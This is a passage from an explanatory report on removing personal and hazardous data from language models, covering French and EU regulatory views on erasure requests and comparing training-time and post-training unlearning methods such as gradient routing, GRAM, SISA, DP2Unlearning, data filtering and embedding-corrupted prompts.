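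CNIL, the French authority, nevertheless takes cost into account. In *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), it weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the company's freedom to conduct its business. That freedom depends partly on the "computational, environmental, human and financial resources" that retraining would need. In *AI and GDPR*, it also accepts technical impossibility and practical difficulties as possible grounds for refusal.

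Two of CNIL's examples suggest when a company may refuse an erasure request. If a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model trained on many public sources, the company may in principle refuse because retraining is so expensive. But if an insurance model reveals how much someone received for a claim, the company must in principle propose a solution. Varga's case resembles the first example because her address was on a public page, but she is not a public figure. It resembles the second because the model reveals personal information, in her case contact details that anyone could misuse.

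CNIL suggests retraining periodically so that many requests can be handled together. The GDPR allows at most three months for a response, including the extension. Retraining Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 GPUs would take about 68 days, so a company would have to start within about three weeks of a request to meet the deadline. Until the next retraining, or if retraining is disproportionate, CNIL recommends filtering the model's output. It prefers general rules that block personal data over a list of people who have objected, because such a list is itself sensitive.

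CNIL also warns that if unlearning improves, companies may have to grant requests that they can now refuse. A company that rightly calls the $79 million in the worked comparison disproportionate would find it much harder to say the same about $450, or even $4,500. It could better argue that nobody has shown that the cheaper method removes the address. Grasshoff and colleagues note that a company using approximate unlearning must verify the result, but there is no standard way to do so.

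The European Union may soon adopt a rule, limited to special categories of data such as health records, that requires a company to remove such data if it finds them in an AI model. The proposed wording, reproduced by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), makes separate provision where removal "requires disproportionate effort". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the European Commission gives having to re-engineer the model as an example. How broadly courts read the phrase would matter a great deal, because changing a few thousand neurons takes far less work than training a new model.

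The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, the position would require a company to delete sensitive data it finds or, if that is technically impossible, to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The rule is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The rule would not cover an ordinary email address like Varga's.

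US regulators have sometimes gone further than requiring retraining. Hutson and colleagues describe how the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models trained on photos it had kept unlawfully. They argue that the remedy should match the harm, and suggest settlements that require a company to remove a person's data if feasible and delete the model if not. A company that claimed removal was too difficult could then lose the whole model.

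## Ways to make removal cheaper

An operator who removes Varga's address from a finished model has to search for the right weights, tune the settings and check the result. A developer can avoid some of that work by deciding before training where the model will store certain information, or by keeping it out of the weights. These designs do not always save work overall, because they require extra work up front even if nobody ever asks for a removal.

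### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, any passage can change any weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced masks that restrict which weights a passage can change. If a is a neuron's activation and m is the mask for the current text, training replaces a with

m · a + (1 − m) · stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The sum always equals a, so the mask doesn't affect the model's prediction. But the gradient that passes back through the neuron shrinks by a factor of m, and with m = 0 the passage cannot change the weights that feed the neuron.

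A developer can make a subject removable by adding spare neurons to some layers, directing what the model learns about that subject into them, and deleting them after training. A short round of fine-tuning then repairs some of the damage. Boglioni and colleagues used similar masked training to plant personal data in LACUNA.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When only some of those stories had labels, routing the labelled ones removed more than leaving them out of the training data did. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the harm grew with the amount of text routed.

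Routing can work better than leaving text out of training because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In a 303-million-parameter model, they routed the token "California" to a single entry of the running sum, and that entry also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. Once the chosen part of the network can predict related text, the rest gets a weaker training signal to learn it.

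Suppose, for example, that the support for a fact is the sum of a shared weight u and a removable weight v, which both start at 0, and that training continues until the sum reaches 1. A labelled passage changes only v, while an unlabelled one changes u and v equally. If half the passages have labels, v changes twice as often as u, so training ends with v = 2/3 and u = 1/3. Deleting v leaves a third of the support. If the developer had discarded the labelled passages instead, the unlabelled ones would have raised u to 1.

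In the largest test, Cloud and colleagues used a 0.7-billion-parameter model and routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general web text, so the immediate damage was not selective. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on web text and two of the biology documents. Afterward, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text. The increase on biology was almost as large when they excluded the 20 routed tokens from the measurement.

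### Masking the weight updates

Blocking the gradient at a neuron's output disturbs the gradients of weights further back and still lets the unwanted text change the neuron's outgoing weights. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) therefore compute every gradient as usual and then set the ones for the shared weights to zero.

Their method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), uses text labelled as unwanted to update only the removable weights. For text labelled as safe, it switches those weights off so that the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains the whole model normally, so absorption can still act on any unwanted text it contains.

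In the main test, Shilov and colleagues used SGTM to train a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each block for biology. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and a second that also left out articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any given level of performance on general subjects, the SGTM model performed worse on biology than both comparison models.

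The removal was also hard to reverse. A model unlearned with RMU regained its original performance on biology after further training on 13 million tokens of biology text. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens, as many as the strictly filtered model and slightly more than the less strictly filtered one (85 million). Some of this resistance may come from SGTM's weaker general performance. Shilov and colleagues also compared the SGTM model with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance, and the two relearned at the same speed in the later stages.

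SGTM slowed learning on general subjects by 5% to 6%. For Llama 3.1 405B, 5% of the estimated training cost would be about $4 million, enough to pay for almost 9,000 separate removals at $450 each. Removing a few email addresses would therefore cost more with SGTM than by working on the finished model, but the information is more likely to be gone. The overhead can be much larger than 5%. In a test that removed Spanish from a bilingual model with 64 million parameters, the SGTM model performed only as well in English as a filtered model that was 80% of the way through training.

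The bilingual test also measured how much information about Spanish leaked into the shared weights. When 20% of the Spanish text had no label, the model learned as much from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would from 965,000, or about 0.7% as many. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. These models are tiny by current standards and too weak for tests of dangerous abilities, so Shilov and colleagues measured loss on harmless stand-in subjects.

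### Removable modules for dual-use knowledge

SGTM produces one model with a subject and one without it. A company might want more versions, such as one with virology for a vetted laboratory and another with cybersecurity for a security firm. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for this purpose in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). The company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

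GRAM adds a small group of neurons, called a module, to every feed-forward layer for each category of dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses. The layer's output is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where E₁ is the ordinary feed-forward layer, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on virology text, the ordinary layer and the virology module both contribute to the prediction, and the module always learns from it. The shared weights learn from it only some of the time. During training on general text, GRAM occasionally switches on a random module so that the model works well with or without it.

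In the main experiment of Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the general weights were frozen only half the time when the model read dual-use text, although the paper's simpler description has them frozen every time. Freezing them more often isolates a subject better but leaves the model less competent at it when the module is on.

Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately filtered models. In one comparison, GRAM scored 0.61 on a topic whose module was off, and a model that had never seen the topic scored 0.65. Both scores are well above zero because general language skill helps with any story.

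The more realistic test used 800-million-parameter models and four categories: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. With one training run, GRAM performed about as well as five models trained separately on differently filtered data. That run used the same compute as training one ordinary model, although up to 10% more feed-forward parameters were active at a time. The four modules add almost 200 million parameters to store. The fivefold saving in compute applies only to a company that wants all five versions, since one that wants a single model without any of the four subjects could filter its data and train once.

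Low-rank updates added to a model trained only on general text did as well as GRAM in this test. GRAM was better when several subjects were switched on at once, which matters because four modules allow 16 combinations. It was also better when half the training text had no labels, with a compute ratio on removed subjects of 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and low-rank updates.

Roland and colleagues also trained GRAM models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary models of the same size, removal worked better as the models got larger, but the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. The 5-billion-parameter model did better than the trend predicted on virology, the subject it was supposed to keep, which they attribute to the way GRAM's settings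 interact with model size.

GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but the test used only about half a million tokens per subject. Roland and colleagues call this a limited adversary and expect more training to recover some of the knowledge. They also don't know whether the separation would last through the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. If a harmful ability depends on the same knowledge as a useful one, no arrangement of modules can separate the two cleanly.

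GRAM is preliminary research. Anthropic has not used it in any production model, and adds that "we're not sure it ever will be".

### Switchable neurons for individual documents

One module per person would be impractical for millions of people. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, came closer to the scale needed for individual requests by letting documents share removable neurons. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of its roughly 6 million articles as a separate source. Each feed-forward layer had 500 neurons that were always active and 8,000 others, called sinks. For each article, a random number generator seeded with its title chose 100 sinks.

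Any two articles share only 100 × 100/8,000 = 1.25 sinks on average, so training on one article changes few of another's sinks. Every article changes the shared neurons, however, which disrupts any fact stored there that appears in only one article. Training therefore stores such a fact in its article's sinks first, and the shared neurons keep mainly what many articles have in common.

To remove an article, the operator stops using its combination of sinks. In tests, the model then lost the facts found only in that article and kept those that appeared elsewhere, much like a model retrained without the article. Its average score on four general tests was 0.560, compared with 0.555 for an ordinary model. A separate model trained with the Harry Potter books as one source relearned them no faster than a model that had never seen them.

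This selection would help Varga only if the developer had grouped all the copies of her address into one source before training. The address was on several dozen websites, so if each page were a source, it would be the kind of repeated fact that ends up in the shared neurons. Ghosal and colleagues name requests that don't match a predefined source as an open problem.

If the weights are released, anyone who has them can turn the removed article's sinks back on unless the operator has permanently set those neurons to zero. But each sink serves about 75,000 articles. With randomly chosen sinks, 55 permanent removals would zero half the pool, and every remaining article would lose about half of its sinks. The switch is therefore much better suited to a company that runs the model on its own servers.

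### Retraining one shard

Sharded training offers a stronger guarantee. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran et al., 2019) introduced SISA, the scheme mentioned earlier that retrains only the model whose shard held the record. To save more work, SISA divides each shard into slices, adds them to training one at a time and saves the model before each addition. The operator can then retrain from the last save before the unwanted data was added.

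This method achieves exact unlearning, but how much computation it saves depends on the number of removal requests and the difficulty of the task. Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Task | Requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | 8 | 4.63 times | less than 2 points |
| House numbers in photographs (SVHN) | 18 | 2.45 times | less than 2 points |
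| Objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNet to about 2 points. Sharding stopped saving time once the number of removal requests reached about three times the number of shards, because by then nearly every shard needed retraining.

Copies of the same information have the same effect as multiple requests. If 40 copies of Varga's address fall at random among S = 20 shards, the expected number of affected shards is

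S · [1 − (1 − 1/S)⁴⁰] = 20 · (1 − 0.95⁴⁰) = 17.4

The operator would have to retrain 17 of the 20 models to remove one address. If all the copies were in one shard, retraining that shard's model would take about a twentieth of the full computation. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that would still cost about $4 million by the earlier estimate, minus whatever the slices save.

Combining the answers also takes a lot of compute, because every shard's model has to run for every token. Each model is weaker because it sees less data. Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues (2025), in *DP2Unlearning*, consider SISA impractical for language models for these reasons and because of the storage the saved models need.

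### Starting from a differentially private model

DP2Unlearning, the alternative that Al Mahmud and colleagues propose, keeps a base model that never learned much about any one record. It relies on differential privacy, which limits how far one person's record can affect the result of training:

P[A(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ R]

In differential privacy, ε limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any set of training results. With ε = 1, including the record can make a set of results at most about 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 10, the limit is about 22,000 times, which guarantees almost no protection.

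The developer first trains the base model under this protection, either by replacing names and other revealing phrases in the text with similar ones chosen at random, or by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise. The second method allows a small extra probability that the protection fails. The developer saves the base model, fine-tunes a copy on the original text and releases the copy. When a removal request arrives, the operator discards the released model and fine-tunes a new copy of the base model on everything except the unwanted data.

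Al Mahmud and colleagues tested this on TOFU's invented authors, and the table gives the times for the version that replaces phrases.

| Model | Ordinary training | Preparing for DP2Unlearning | Retraining for one request | DP2Unlearning for one request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 34 minutes | 57 minutes | 33 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 minutes | 164 minutes | 96 minutes | 45 minutes |

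Preparation takes about two thirds longer than ordinary training, but each removal takes about half as long as retraining, so the method saves time from the second request onwards. With 5% of the authors removed, Llama-2-7B had a utility of 0.53, compared with 0.57 for a retrained model, and a statistical test detected no difference between the two models' answers about the removed authors.

These savings may not apply to pretraining. The "retraining" in the table is fine-tuning, on 4,000 questions and answers, of a model that had already learned English. DP2Unlearning was faster because it passed over those questions half as many times, but developers often pass over pretraining text only once, so there may be no passes to cut. Even if removal took half as much computation as retraining, one request would cost about $40 million for Llama 3.1 405B.

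The guarantee is also weaker than SISA's because, as Bourtoule and colleagues point out, differential privacy makes each record's contribution small but never zero. Al Mahmud and colleagues reply that complete removal goes further than the law requires, since data that no longer identify anyone fall outside the GDPR. Repetition weakens the limit. If each copy of Varga's address counts as a separate record with ε = 1, the limit grows by a factor of e per copy and reaches e⁴⁰ for 40 copies, which is too large to protect her. To avoid this, the developer would have to find all copies of her address before training and treat them as one record.

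### Filtering the training data

If a developer knows in advance what a model should not learn, they can leave it out of the training data instead of removing it later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter.

The filter first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then determined which of the remaining documents to discard. Because the classifier processed so few documents, filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

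The filtered models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, about 600 times as much text per subject as in GRAM's relearning test. Earlier defences, applied after training, had failed within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, for instance from a search tool.

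Filters also discard useful text. Shilov and colleagues report that when the classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. A less strict classifier would let more hazardous text through, and a developer who discovered that text after training would have no module to delete.

Filtering could have protected Varga, even though nobody knew she would object. Email addresses have a recognisable form, so the developer could have replaced all of them with a placeholder before training. Other personal details, such as an illness mentioned in a blog post, would be harder to filter. Filtering also doesn't remove anything from a model that has already been trained.

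### Changing the prompt and leaving the weights alone

Embedding-Corrupted Prompts (2024), the method that Liu and colleagues tested on 100 models, needs no preparation before training. A small classifier estimates the probability that each prompt concerns a subject the model is meant to forget. If the probability is above a threshold, the software changes one entry in each token's embedding before the prompt reaches the model, which then answers the altered prompt. All other prompts are left unchanged.

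The operator has to choose how strongly to corrupt the embeddings. Liu and colleagues adjust a single number, σ, until the model scores about as well on the forgotten subject as one that never learned it, which on a multiple-choice test means guessing. If d(σ) is the gap between the two scores, they estimate its slope by trying a slightly larger and a slightly smaller σ:

slope ≈ [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / 2μ

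This takes only ordinary runs of the model, so the operator needs no gradients, no extra memory for training and no search for neurons. Liu and colleagues say the computation required doesn't grow with the size of the model. That is true of training the classifier, but each trial of σ runs the large model. The classifier also reads every prompt. If it has 1 billion parameters and the main model has 405 billion, it adds about 0.25% to the computation needed to process the prompt.

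Corrupting the prompt reveals less about which subjects the operator has blocked than a fixed refusal would, although a refusal would be simpler. A model that had never seen the data would rarely refuse, and a corrupted prompt usually produces an ordinary wrong answer instead.

The method leaves all the information in the model. Liu and colleagues assume that users can only send prompts and see the results, because anyone with the weights could run the model without the classifier. For requests about particular people, they train the classifier on the whole forget set and don't require it to recognise anything beyond that set. It might therefore miss a question about "the hydrologist who organised the conference". The operator also has to keep Varga's details to train the classifier, which creates a sensitive list of the kind the French regulator advises against.

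### Comparing the approaches

The approaches differ most in what the developer has to decide before training.

| Approach | When most of the cost falls | What the developer must know before training | Use for one person's later request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient routing, SGTM, GRAM | During training | The subjects to isolate, with some labelled examples | None, unless the data fall into an isolated subject |
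| Switchable neurons | During training | How to group documents into sources | Good if one source holds all the copies |
| SISA | At each request and each answer | Which shard holds each record, but not which records are sensitive | Good if one shard holds all the copies |
| DP2Unlearning | During training and at each request | Which text to protect, or nothing if noise protects all of it | Good, but with a weaker guarantee and at about half the cost of retraining |
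| Filtering | Before training | What to leave out | None |
| Embedding-Corrupted Prompts | At each prompt | Nothing | Good while the company controls access to the model |

Developers are known to use the simpler approaches, mainly against hazardous knowledge. Shilov and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that filter pretraining data. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse harmful requests and uses classifiers to screen prompts and answers. Removable modules may be more attractive for models with public weights, because a developer can delete a module before anyone downloads the model. *GRAM momentum edition*, a newsletter from GRAM's co-developer AE Studio, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named the research among promising ways to make such models safer.

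Varga's model has already finished training, so only Embedding-Corrupted Prompts could help her without a new training run. Liu and colleagues stress speed because a model can keep revealing information until removal is finished. The model's operator could install a classifier first, then edit the weights and run a relearning test.
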